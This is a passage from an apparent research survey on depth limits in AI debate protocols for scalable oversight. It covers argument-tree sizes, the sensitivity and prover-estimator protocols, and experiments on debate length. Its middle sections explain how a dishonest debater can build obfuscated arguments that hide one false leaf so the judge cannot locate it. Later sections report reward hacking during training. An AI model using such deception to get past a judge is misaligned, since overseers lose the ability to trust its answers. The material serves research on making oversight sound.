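Dalvi and colleagues had three trained students write 1,840 entailment trees for questions from school science tests. Each tree shows how a set of facts leads to the answer. The average tree had 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, and most steps combined two statements into a conclusion. Half the trees had one or two steps, and the rest had 3 to 17.

A tree with three steps has two levels if two of the steps are side by side, or three if each step depends on the one before. If every step combines two statements, the largest trees, which have 17 steps, have between 5 and 17 levels.

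One of the examples, which a language model wrote after training on these trees, explains why cheese won't melt in a fridge. It has three steps and seven nodes, so it is about average in size:

1. Things in a cold place stay cold, and a fridge cools things, so something in a fridge stays cold.
2. The cheese is in the fridge, so it stays cold.
3. Cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures, so the cheese won't melt.

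The third step establishes the answer, and the other two support one of its premises. The longest path therefore has three levels, with the claim that the cheese won't melt at the top and the fact that a fridge cools things at the bottom.

The subject and the instructions both affect the depth of these trees. School science questions rarely need long arguments, but the instructions called for a lot of detail. The students tried to include everything a young child would need to know, and each step was supposed to make only one inference. Writing and reviewing a tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole collection took around 600 paid hours. The time required may have discouraged more elaborate trees, although some writers continued to 17 steps.

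Questions about everyday behavior seem to need a similar number of steps. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) reports an average of 4.26 steps for the school science trees and 4.71 for a collection about everyday situations. The first figure is higher than Dalvi and colleagues' average, perhaps because each step in this count combines only two statements. The counting method may therefore affect the average more than the subject does.

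The leaves are mostly simple facts, such as that a mirror reflects light. Many come from a collection of science facts available to the writers, who could add their own when something was missing. Most readers would accept these facts without further support, so they are good places to stop an explanation, but nobody tried to show that they were false.

### Where online arguments stop

Maps of online arguments are often much larger. On Kialo, a debating website, users post arguments for or against a main claim, then for or against one another's arguments. *GraphNLI* (2022) describes 1,560 Kialo discussions with an average of 204 arguments. The median is 68, so a few very large discussions raise the average.

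These sizes are a poor guide to depth. A discussion with 68 arguments could have 67 direct replies to the main claim and a depth of 1, or be a single chain with a depth of 67. A level on Kialo also means something different from a level in recursive debate. In recursive debate, a claim's subclaims should establish it together, so one false subclaim can defeat it, whereas a claim on Kialo can have ten separate arguments in its favor and still hold if any one of them fails.

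A branch on Kialo ends when nobody replies, perhaps because the last argument is obvious or because people have lost interest. *Who has the last word?* (Boschi, Young and colleagues, 2019) shows how much where a branch ends can affect the apparent result. In its model, an argument stands if nobody attacks it or if every argument that attacks it falls.

Suppose one user makes a claim, another objects and a third rebuts the objection. If nobody answers the rebuttal, it stands, so the objection falls and the original claim stands. If a fourth user then attacks the rebuttal, the rebuttal falls, the objection stands and the claim falls. In a chain made up entirely of attacks, each additional level reverses the result. Boschi and colleagues found that unanswered arguments in real Kialo discussions strongly influenced which other arguments stood. A recursive debate that let unanswered arguments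 stand at its depth limit would have the same problem, since one extra round could change the winner.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) represents the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men* as three graphs, one for each act. The graphs contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 55 of the 80 links between arguments are attacks. The playwright decided how far the jurors would pursue each point about the murder case, so even a realistic argument may leave out steps that a real opponent would dispute.

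Software that divides claims also needs a stopping rule. In *syncIALO*, Betz provides a program that creates artificial Kialo discussions. It adds arguments for and against each claim, then does the same for each new argument until it reaches a maximum depth set by the user.

*Tree-of-Debate* (2025) describes a more flexible rule. Two simulated researchers debate which of two scientific papers makes the better contribution to a topic. Each node is a round of debate, and a branch ends when the argument no longer seems to be making progress. This can prevent pointless rounds, but a stalled argument may be just as hard for a layperson to judge as the original claim.

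Safety engineers also organize arguments into trees. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or has some other important property. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) uses a simplified tree to estimate how many decisions reviewers have to make. The illustrated tree has three levels below the main claim, two of subclaims and one of evidence. With four subclaims per claim and two pieces of evidence for each of the lowest claims, reviewers would have to assess 32 pieces of evidence. The researchers call this regular tree artificial and note that real assurance cases vary much more, so the three levels are an assumption.

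### Why an opponent would go deeper

A written argument usually stops at claims its intended readers already believe. An opponent in a debate can go deeper by challenging those claims, and has good reason to look for them.

The fridge example shows how a leaf can turn into a dispute. An opponent could attack the statement that cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures, because ice is cold and still melts in an ordinary fridge. The defender would then need a narrower claim, such as that cheese melts only at temperatures far above those in a fridge. The opponent could ask which cheese, what temperature the fridge is set to, and whether softening counts as melting. The original answer was right, but defending a premise one level below it now takes two or three more levels of argument.

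Debaters may also have to defend the steps between claims. Dalvi and colleagues accepted a step if a person would typically draw the conclusion from the statements below it. That is a sensible standard for an explanation, but an opponent in a debate only has to find a case where the usual conclusion doesn't follow. If the rules let debaters recurse into whether the subclaims support the answer, every step in a written tree is another possible branch.

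Experts leave out even more steps than other writers. In a debate, an honest expert has to either justify any shortcuts to the judge or present the whole argument, so counting the steps in an expert's notes would understate the argument's depth.

The physics trees leave out some possible disputes. To avoid long arguments about what a puzzle meant, Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask questions of a "question-definer", who gave binding answers about the wording without seeing the debate. This makes sense in an experiment about physics. In a debate about whether a policy is fair or a medical treatment is safe, the meaning of "fair" or "safe" may be the main disagreement, and there may be nobody with the authority to settle it.

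Debates can also be shallower than written arguments. If both sides agree on a claim, they don't need to discuss it, even if a textbook would spend several pages on it. An honest debater can choose an argument that is easy for the judge to check. But Barnes and Christiano show that a dishonest debater can still extend an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can locate the error, to any depth.

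### A rough range

The table brings the main figures together. Levels marked with an asterisk are calculations from the number of nodes or steps.

| Arguments | Levels | Width | Size | What set the depth | Leaves | Relevance to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics puzzles, Barnes and Christiano | 3 to 30* for a finished tree of 61 nodes | 2 to 4 assumed | Two trees with about 30 nodes and one with more than 20, all unfinished | The subject and the judge's knowledge, but the writers stopped early | Mostly not reached | Direct |
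| Film reviews, Ought | 2 | About 3 subclaims | 4.2 claims plus quotations | A cap in the instructions | Quotations that may be misleading out of context | Close analogy |
| Books, Wu and colleagues | Usually 3 | 10 to 13 at the bottom, 2 to 8 above | About 224 nodes | The book's length and the model's reading limit | Short passages that people can read | Analogy |
| School science, Dalvi and colleagues | 2 or 3* for three steps, 5 to 17* for the largest trees | Usually 2 | 7.6 nodes on average | The subject and the required detail | Simple facts that nobody challenged | Analogy |
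| Kialo discussions, *GraphNLI* | 1 to 67* for the median size | Varies | Median of 68 arguments | How long users kept replying | Arguments without a reply | Weak analogy |

Only the physics trees are direct evidence of how deep a recursive debate needs to go. They suggest a working range of about 3 to 10 levels for a short puzzle with an agreed meaning. The figure of 3 assumes that a 61-node tree is four claims wide and grows evenly. The figure of 10 assumes that "Three bergs" is two claims wide and that nearly all of its nodes lie along the branch that reached a leaf. Both assumptions could be wrong, and a lopsided tree could easily exceed 10 levels.

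The other projects show that people can often divide a text or explain a simple fact in two or three levels. That isn't a good reason to choose a limit of three, because most of those trees stopped at a cap, at a fact the writer expected readers to accept, or when people stopped replying. The range could be quite different for disputed questions in law, history or policy.

Even for physics, a debate at the upper end of the range, ten levels deep, would use nearly all of the judge's time under the OpenAI rules.

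## How depth trades judge time against soundness

Going down another level gives the judge a smaller claim to check, but a challenger who can't find the error must guess again where it is, and may guess wrong. A higher depth limit can therefore make a false answer more likely to survive.

### One false leaf among many

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can defend a false claim so that the opponent can only guess where the error is. Call the false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50 percent likely to be true, and splits F into two subclaims:

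1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The two subclaims together imply F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So subclaim 2 is false if A is true, and subclaim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose the challenger attacks subclaim 1. The dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and splits the claim that A is true into "if B, then A" and "if that conditional holds, then A".

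| A | B | "If B, then A" | "If that holds, then A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true claim splits into two true subclaims, and a false claim into one true and one false. The debater can't split a claim A into the simpler pair "B" and "if B, then A", because a false B would give a true A a false subclaim and the challenger a second target.

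After d levels of splitting there are 2<sup>d</sup> leaves, and exactly one is false. A challenger who guesses at every level finds it with probability 2<sup>−d</sup>, which is 1 in 4 after two levels, 1 in 32 after five and 1 in 1,024 after ten. If the challenger guesses wrong even once, the judge sees a true leaf and the false answer wins.

The method also works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the dishonest debater's answer is right but only about 50 percent likely to be true if that answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough useful false assumptions to support almost anything.

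### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every step.

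The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent doubts, because a true answer may also need a long argument. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the argument contains an error without saying where. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, a defender who trusts it and an opponent who doesn't. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

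Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. Computers can quickly show that RSA-2048, a huge number, is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the opponent could always tell which range contained a factor, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

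They don't expect this particular trick to succeed. The honest debater could explain that checking whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence for the honest proof than for the dishonest one. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike.

Obfuscated arguments can remove the efficiency that makes recursion attractive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) analyzes a debate with two levels. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a human, so the full explanation has 1,000,000 steps. In a recursive debate, the system writes out its 1,000 steps, the opponent disputes one, and the system explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the opponent doesn't know which step is wrong, it may have to ask for all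 1,000 explanations.

The post suggests letting the challenger test whether the other debater can answer such questions. In the factoring example, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The challenger knows the answer, so it can expose a copy that only pretends to know. But the test question has to look just like the real one, and for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, such a question is too hard to produce. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count as evidence only if the two questions were similarly difficult, and that the researchers didn't know how to define similar difficulty in a useful way.

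Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if debaters could find its flaws by choosing paths at random. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it would take many errors to make it fail.

### Choosing subclaims by how much they matter

The protocol by Li and colleagues makes this idea precise using fractional block sensitivity (ρ), which measures how easily a few hidden errors among the subclaims can flip the main claim.

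Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 published papers support it, and Alice says 40 do. If the claim is false, at most 30 papers support it, so at least 10 of the 40 are errors. If each of the 40 papers has a weight of 1/10, any set of errors large enough to flip the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The 40 papers together have a weight of 4, so ρ is 4.

In general, every subclaim gets a weight of 0 or more, so that any set of errors that would flip the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition is ρ.

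| When the main claim is true | Subclaims that Alice says are true | Errors needed to flip it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 subclaims are true (AND) | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| More than half are true | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| More than half are true | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| More than half are true | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| More than half are true | 60 | 30 | 2 |

When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, because an error in any one of them makes the whole claim false. With a two-thirds majority, ρ is 4 whether there are 60 papers or 6,000.

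Before the debate, everyone agrees on the depth d, the highest permitted value of ρ and the rule for combining subclaims. The debate then has these steps:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses if her answers don't lead to the claim under the agreed rule.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. She loses if it is above the limit.
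4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, he picks each of the 40 supporting papers with a chance of 1 in 40 and never picks one of the other 20.
5. Alice splits that subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down d levels.
6. The judge answers the question at the leaf. Alice wins if her answer is the same.

Steps 2 and 3 are calculations, so the judge checks only one leaf in each run. Bob has to understand how Alice's answers combine, but he doesn't have to know which are wrong, so Alice can't lower his chances by making her errors hard to find.

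### The chance of catching a false answer

If Alice's original answer is false, she loses a run with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>. The proof follows the error down one level at a time.

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. At least one of her answers about the subclaims must be wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Correcting all her wrong answers would flip the claim, so their total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

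Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. The chance that Bob follows an error through all d levels is therefore at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>. If he does, the judge sees at the leaf that Alice is wrong.

This probability can be small, but an honest Alice with a suitable argument tree wins every run as long as the judge makes no mistakes. The debate can therefore be repeated many times, and her answer rejected if she loses once. The table shows how many runs it takes to catch a false answer with 95 percent probability when each claim has 60 subclaims.

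| Depth | Leaves in the tree | Chance per run with two-thirds majorities | Runs needed with two-thirds majorities | Runs needed with AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 179 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 10,784 |
| 3 | 216,000 | 1 in 64 | 191 | About 647,000 |

With two-thirds majorities at depth 3, 191 random checks can replace checking all 216,000 leaves. If each check takes 10 minutes, the judge needs less than 2 hours at depth 1, about 8 hours at depth 2 and about 32 hours at depth 3. With AND, random checks take longer than checking every leaf once, because Bob may pick the same leaf repeatedly.

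Developers could also use a single run in training and increase the penalty for losing. If a false answer earns 1 point when it survives, the penalty must exceed ρ<sup>d</sup> − 1 points for lying to lose points on average. At ρ = 4 and depth 3, that is 63 points. Because real judges make mistakes, honest debaters would sometimes incur this penalty too.

The halving protocol for computations also uses AND, since both halves must be correct, so ρ is 2. After 20 halvings, a challenger who picks halves at random finds the faulty step about once in a million debates, while one who can rerun the computation finds it every time.

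### Why a better protocol would need different assumptions

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every claim in a tree of depth d has sensitivity at least ρ, and a checker asks m questions about the tree's leaves. Then some other set of answers to the leaves reverses the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m × ρ<sup>−d</sup>.

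The checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>d</sup> questions to be right 95 percent of the time in both cases. With ρ = 4, that means 4 questions at depth 1, 15 at depth 2 and 58 at depth 3. The protocol's 11, 47 and 191 runs are about three times as many, but they grow at the same rate.

The reason is easiest to see with AND. If one of 216,000 leaves is false and indistinguishable from the rest, a checker who looks at 100 will almost certainly miss it. The general proof assumes that every leaf is a different question and that the only way to learn how a human would answer it is to ask one.

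The lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In the formal model, Bob can also consult human judgment, which in practice would mean predicting what the judge would say. He could search many paths himself and then show the judge one leaf where Alice is wrong. The judge might need only one check, but the debaters would still have to do the search.

### When the judge makes mistakes

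Li and colleagues assume that the judge always answers the leaf correctly. A simple model with made-up error rates shows how judge errors affect the choice of depth.

Suppose a debate stops after j levels, and the judge is wrong about the remaining claim with probability e. Let p be the probability that the path still contains the flaw if the original answer is false. A true answer loses only when the judge makes a mistake, so its loss rate is e. A false answer loses if the path contains the flaw and the judge sees it, or if the path misses the flaw and the judge makes a mistake, so its loss rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The two rates differ by p(1 − 2e).

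If smaller claims are easier to judge, e falls as the debate goes deeper. The table compares a challenger who knows where the flaw is (p is always 1) with one who guesses between two subclaims at every level (p is 2<sup>−j</sup>).

| Levels before the cut | Judge's error rate | Difference if the challenger knows the flaw | Difference if the challenger guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
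| 1 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Three levels are best with a challenger who knows the flaw, but the best limit for a single debate is 1 if the challenger guesses. The second level raises 1 − 2e from 0.40 to 0.70 but halves the chance that the path contains the flaw. A fourth level wouldn't be worthwhile for the guesser even with a perfect judge, because the difference would be at most 1/16 (about 0.06), which is less than with no recursion at all.

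These figures slightly understate the value of depth over many debates, where a limit of 2 does about as well as a limit of 1 because the judge rejects fewer true answers and the results are less noisy. But a dishonest debater who can choose its argument will choose one whose flaw nobody can locate, so the 0.90 in the table can't be relied on for a limit of 3.

Judge errors also add up over many runs. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5 percent of leaves, and a single loss is enough to reject an answer. A true answer wins all 11 runs at depth 1 with probability 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or 57 percent, so the judge rejects it 43 percent of the time. With the 47 runs needed at depth 2, the judge rejects 91 percent of true answers, and with the 191 runs at depth 3, it rejects nearly all of them.

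Allowing a few losses helps at depth 1. If there are 26 runs and it takes four losses to reject an answer, the judge rejects about 4 percent of true answers and still catches 95 percent of false ones. At depth 3, the path contains the flaw in only 1 of 64 runs. A true answer loses 5 percent of runs and a false one 6.4 percent, so it takes roughly 3,000 runs to tell them apart with the same reliability. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, and more runs won't help if the judge misunderstands the same concept every time.

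### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, handles obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring the challenger to find the error. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for subclaims. When Alice, the prover, picks a subclaim for the next round, she also says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to how far off his probability is.

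Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims that all have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 75 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says 75 percent is too low. If this is the last round, the judge checks the subclaim. Alice gains 0.25 points if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Since three of the four are true, her average gain is 0.

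If all four subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.25 points whichever one she picks. Bob can therefore use his uncertainty against an obfuscated argument, but is penalized for exaggerating it against an honest one.

This works less well if the claim has 60 subclaims that all have to be true. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 98.3 percent chance of being true. An honest Alice who knows that he is wrong can gain only 0.017 points. Bob has spread one large error about the main claim over 60 subclaims, so each small error loses him few points.

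The protocol therefore requires stability. A claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the main claim's probability is off by at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ρ is the same quantity as fractional block sensitivity. An earlier version of their proof contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other subclaims. Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the sensitivity protocol paper, found and fixed the error, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

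The protocol assumes that d levels are always enough to reach a question the judge can answer. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob gains more than she lost earlier. The last round is worth up to 1 point. An honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> points overall, which is 1/256 of a point if ρ is 4 and d is 3. A fourth level would reduce this minimum to 1/1,024.

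Greater depth thus weakens the training signal, although less than in a simple recursive debate. There, if Bob picks subclaims at random regardless of their weights, he may need about q<sup>d</sup> debates to catch one flaw at depth d, where q is the number of subclaims per claim. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ<sup>d</sup>, which is far fewer if ρ is much smaller than q.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, the amount of computation he needs contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and more than a billion for ten. Each additional level requires him to be more accurate, which multiplies his computation by at least ρ<sup>2</sup>, or 16 if ρ is 4. The theory therefore applies to narrow trees, and splitting a claim into 60 papers would be infeasible.

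Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee than the protocol by Li and colleagues, where honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the chance of catching a false answer applies to every question. In prover-estimator debate, Alice settles on a strategy first, and Bob then has some strategy that works against it on average over the questions, so Alice may still get a small share of them wrong. To approximate this arrangement, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times as often as Alice.

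Both protocols reject true answers that have only fragile arguments. In prover-estimator debate, fragile arguments don't help false answers on average either, because the proof that dishonesty fails doesn't require arguments to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and use debate for claims that depend on a large body of uncertain evidence.

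### Reading a few bits of a long debate

The judge doesn't have to read everything the debaters write, so judge time and debate length can be limited separately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. This count includes any bits the judge reads from the original question.

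Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, computes the answer to a question. As in the cross-examination version of the 2023 protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one mistake, here a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more for the gate's output and two inputs. That is about 23 bits of a debate more than a million bits long.

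The debaters can move down from the final output, one gate at a time, until they reach an input that the judge can check. The judge then reads the whole path, which is up to 1,001 bits in a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000. Writing out the entire computation instead makes the debate about a thousand times longer but cuts the judge's reading by more than 97 percent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading O(log n) bits, meaning that the number of bits it reads grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, n. If the question has a million bits and the answer can depend on any of them, the judge needs to read at least about 20. Each bit it reads can direct it to one of two places next, so a judge that read fewer could never reach some parts of the question.

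These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always knows which bits the judge should read. With limited computing power, he doesn't know this in an obfuscated argument, and a judge who reads only 23 bits depends on him to find the right ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read when the debaters have limited computing power.

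The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort. Twenty-three bits take up as much space as three letters, but the judge can use them only if they already know what the numbered gate is supposed to do. The judge may need earlier rounds for context. Even so, a format that shows the judge only the disputed passage and its context could fit more levels into the same amount of reading than the OpenAI rules, which show every round.

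### Stopping before all the facts are out

A debate without recursion can also end before the judge has seen enough evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model of this called feature debate. In the model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals the value of one feature per round, so after N rounds the judge has seen 2N features and makes the best possible estimate of the answer from them. Each debater is rewarded for giving an answer closer to this estimate than the opponent's.

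The debaters can't profitably lie about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. But they can choose what to reveal, and a debater who is losing can waste its turns on irrelevant features.

Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N features. An honest debater can then reveal all of these features, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee can fail when there are fewer rounds than relevant features.

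Suppose ten coins are hidden and the question is whether the number of heads is even. In a debate of nine rounds, one debater reveals nine of the coins while the other talks about irrelevant facts. The last coin could still make the number even or odd, so the judge thinks both are equally likely, just as before the debate. A tenth round would settle the question.

Now suppose the question is what share of the coins show heads, and the true answer is 70 percent. One debater wants a high estimate and reveals heads, while the other reveals tails. For three rounds they cancel each other out, and the judge's estimate stays at 50 percent. After that, there are no more tails to reveal, and every round brings the estimate 5 percentage points closer to the truth. It is off by 10 points after five rounds and exactly right after seven. Stopping this debate early makes the estimate somewhat less accurate,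 whereas stopping the debate about even and odd a single round early makes it worthless.

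## Experiments that vary the length or depth of debate

Experimenters have mostly varied the length of debates by adding a critique, a rebuttal or another round about the same answer, which leaves the depth at zero. Their results are therefore weak evidence about where to set a depth limit, but they help show when a judge benefits from hearing more.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which tested people on reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates with one turn and then with two, and neither helped people answer hard questions about long passages. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had better results, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to more persuasive debaters. Because the debaters changed between these experiments, comparing them doesn't show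 the effect of extra turns.

In most of the successful experiments, the judge could not see the material the debaters were discussing. Each turn can then give the judge new evidence, as in feature debate, so a longer debate may help even if the arguments are poor. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge sees everything the debaters see, debate can do worse than letting the judge answer alone.

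### Adding a critique and a rebuttal

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests short debates on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. A stronger model proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model judges. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance. A single independent critique provided most of the advantage that debate had over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

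The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In two pairs of models, the critic was about as good as the judge, and debate had no effect. Those judges also checked far fewer answers once a critic joined.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability. Debate beat consultancy when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6, when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when a smaller Qwen model judged a larger one. These judges are only somewhat weaker than the debaters, so they may have been able to settle many disputes without recursion.

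Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found rebuttals more useful. Its experiment imitates training by repeatedly selecting the answers that the judge rates highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which comes to more than 52,000 texts. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single word, "yes" or "no". The researchers then calculated how often the selected answer would be correct.

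On ten programming problems, selecting answers without debate raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct answers. Adding a critique prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids. On Lean proofs, however, it made the judge more likely to approve but the selected proofs less likely to be correct.

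A longer debate also contains more text, which could help by itself. The researchers tested this by giving the first model as much extra thinking text as the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. The main experiment used only 28 questions, although a repeat with 30 randomly selected questions showed similar trends.

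Arcadia Alignment calls its longer formats "deeper", but every turn is about the same proposed solution. Its results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that rebuttals are unnecessary, because *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures the judge's performance, whereas Arcadia Alignment measures the accuracy of answers selected for pleasing the judge. Rebuttals could make little difference to the average verdict and still help with the unusual answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

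*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares different numbers of turns during training on mathematics problems. In the simplest version, one model submits a solution and the judge rewards it directly. According to the researchers' summary, the reward kept rising in this version, while the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

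When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding Bob's critique kept its verdicts closer to the truth during training and helped Alice solve more of the test problems. Adding Alice's reply improved both results further. Training with all three turns under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with two turns under the normal judge, so the extra turn partly made up for the weaker judge.

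Adding a rebuttal lengthens the debate but also gives the last word to the defender instead of the critic, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length. With a rebuttal, the judge in the Lean experiments approved more proofs and the selected proofs were worse, as one would expect if the last speaker had an advantage. Comparing a single critique with a critique, rebuttal and second critique would give a better estimate of the effect of length, because the critic would speak last in both.

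### Three to five rounds

Further rounds seem to help less. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses copies of the model Qwen3-14B to judge whether an AI system's answers are unsafe. The measure of success is kappa, an agreement score that is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
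|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round accounts for about 77 percent of the improvement between zero and three rounds. The researchers blame the later decline on noise and accumulated errors, but the drop is only 0.011, so it could be due to chance. Five rounds cost about 62 percent more than one.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tests debates of one to five rounds between Llama-3 and Gemma-2 on questions about culture. The final answers were most accurate after a single round, at 79.7 percent. In longer debates, Llama-3 sometimes repeated itself instead of advancing the discussion.

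Harder questions may benefit from a few more rounds. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models answered 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the majority answer counted as the result. Accuracy and agreement among the models both rose between the first and fourth rounds and then largely leveled off, so the researchers capped debates at four rounds.

Agreement between judges can be misleading. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studies a panel of model judges that decide whether answers are correct and then discuss their verdicts. In one version of the analysis, with six judges and 298 cases, the judges were unanimous in 55.4 percent of cases before discussion, 95.3 percent after one round, and 99.3 percent after three. In the main analysis, accuracy barely changed, but every wrong decision became unanimous.

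The arguments caused little of the increase in agreement. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing the others' views produced 79.6 percent of it, and showing them the others' verdicts without reasons brought the share to 91.5 percent. When judges changed their verdict, they nearly always moved toward the majority they had seen.

This weakens the case for Irving and colleagues' suggestion to choose a cap based on when the judges' opinions settle, because a panel can settle after one round without becoming more accurate. A better test would also check the verdicts against known answers.

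| Study | Task | Who decides | Lengths compared | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Code and logic | Weaker model | With and without rebuttals | No measurable change |
| Arcadia Alignment | Code, puzzles and Lean proofs | Weaker model | Answer only, with critique, with rebuttal | Rebuttal helps on two tasks and hurts on Lean |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Mathematics | Weakened model | One, two and three turns | Each turn helps |
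| *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* | Unsafe answers | Model judge | 0 to 5 rounds | Best at 3 |
| *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* | Cultural questions | Final answer of a two-model debate | 1 to 5 rounds | Best at 1 |
| *When Order Matters* | Science questions | Majority of three models | Several rounds | Most gains by round 4 |
| *Unanimity Without Persuasion* | Checking answers | Panel of models | Before discussion and after each of 3 rounds | More agreement, little change in accuracy |

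### Stopping when the experts agree

Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary debate with disagreement resolution, a method that can end early. They selected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debate, each expert had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts tried to find the truth together and could adopt each other's answer. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns.

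The table shows how often two weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, chose the correct answer on average. The last row shows how often the more accurate expert in each pair was right before any discussion.

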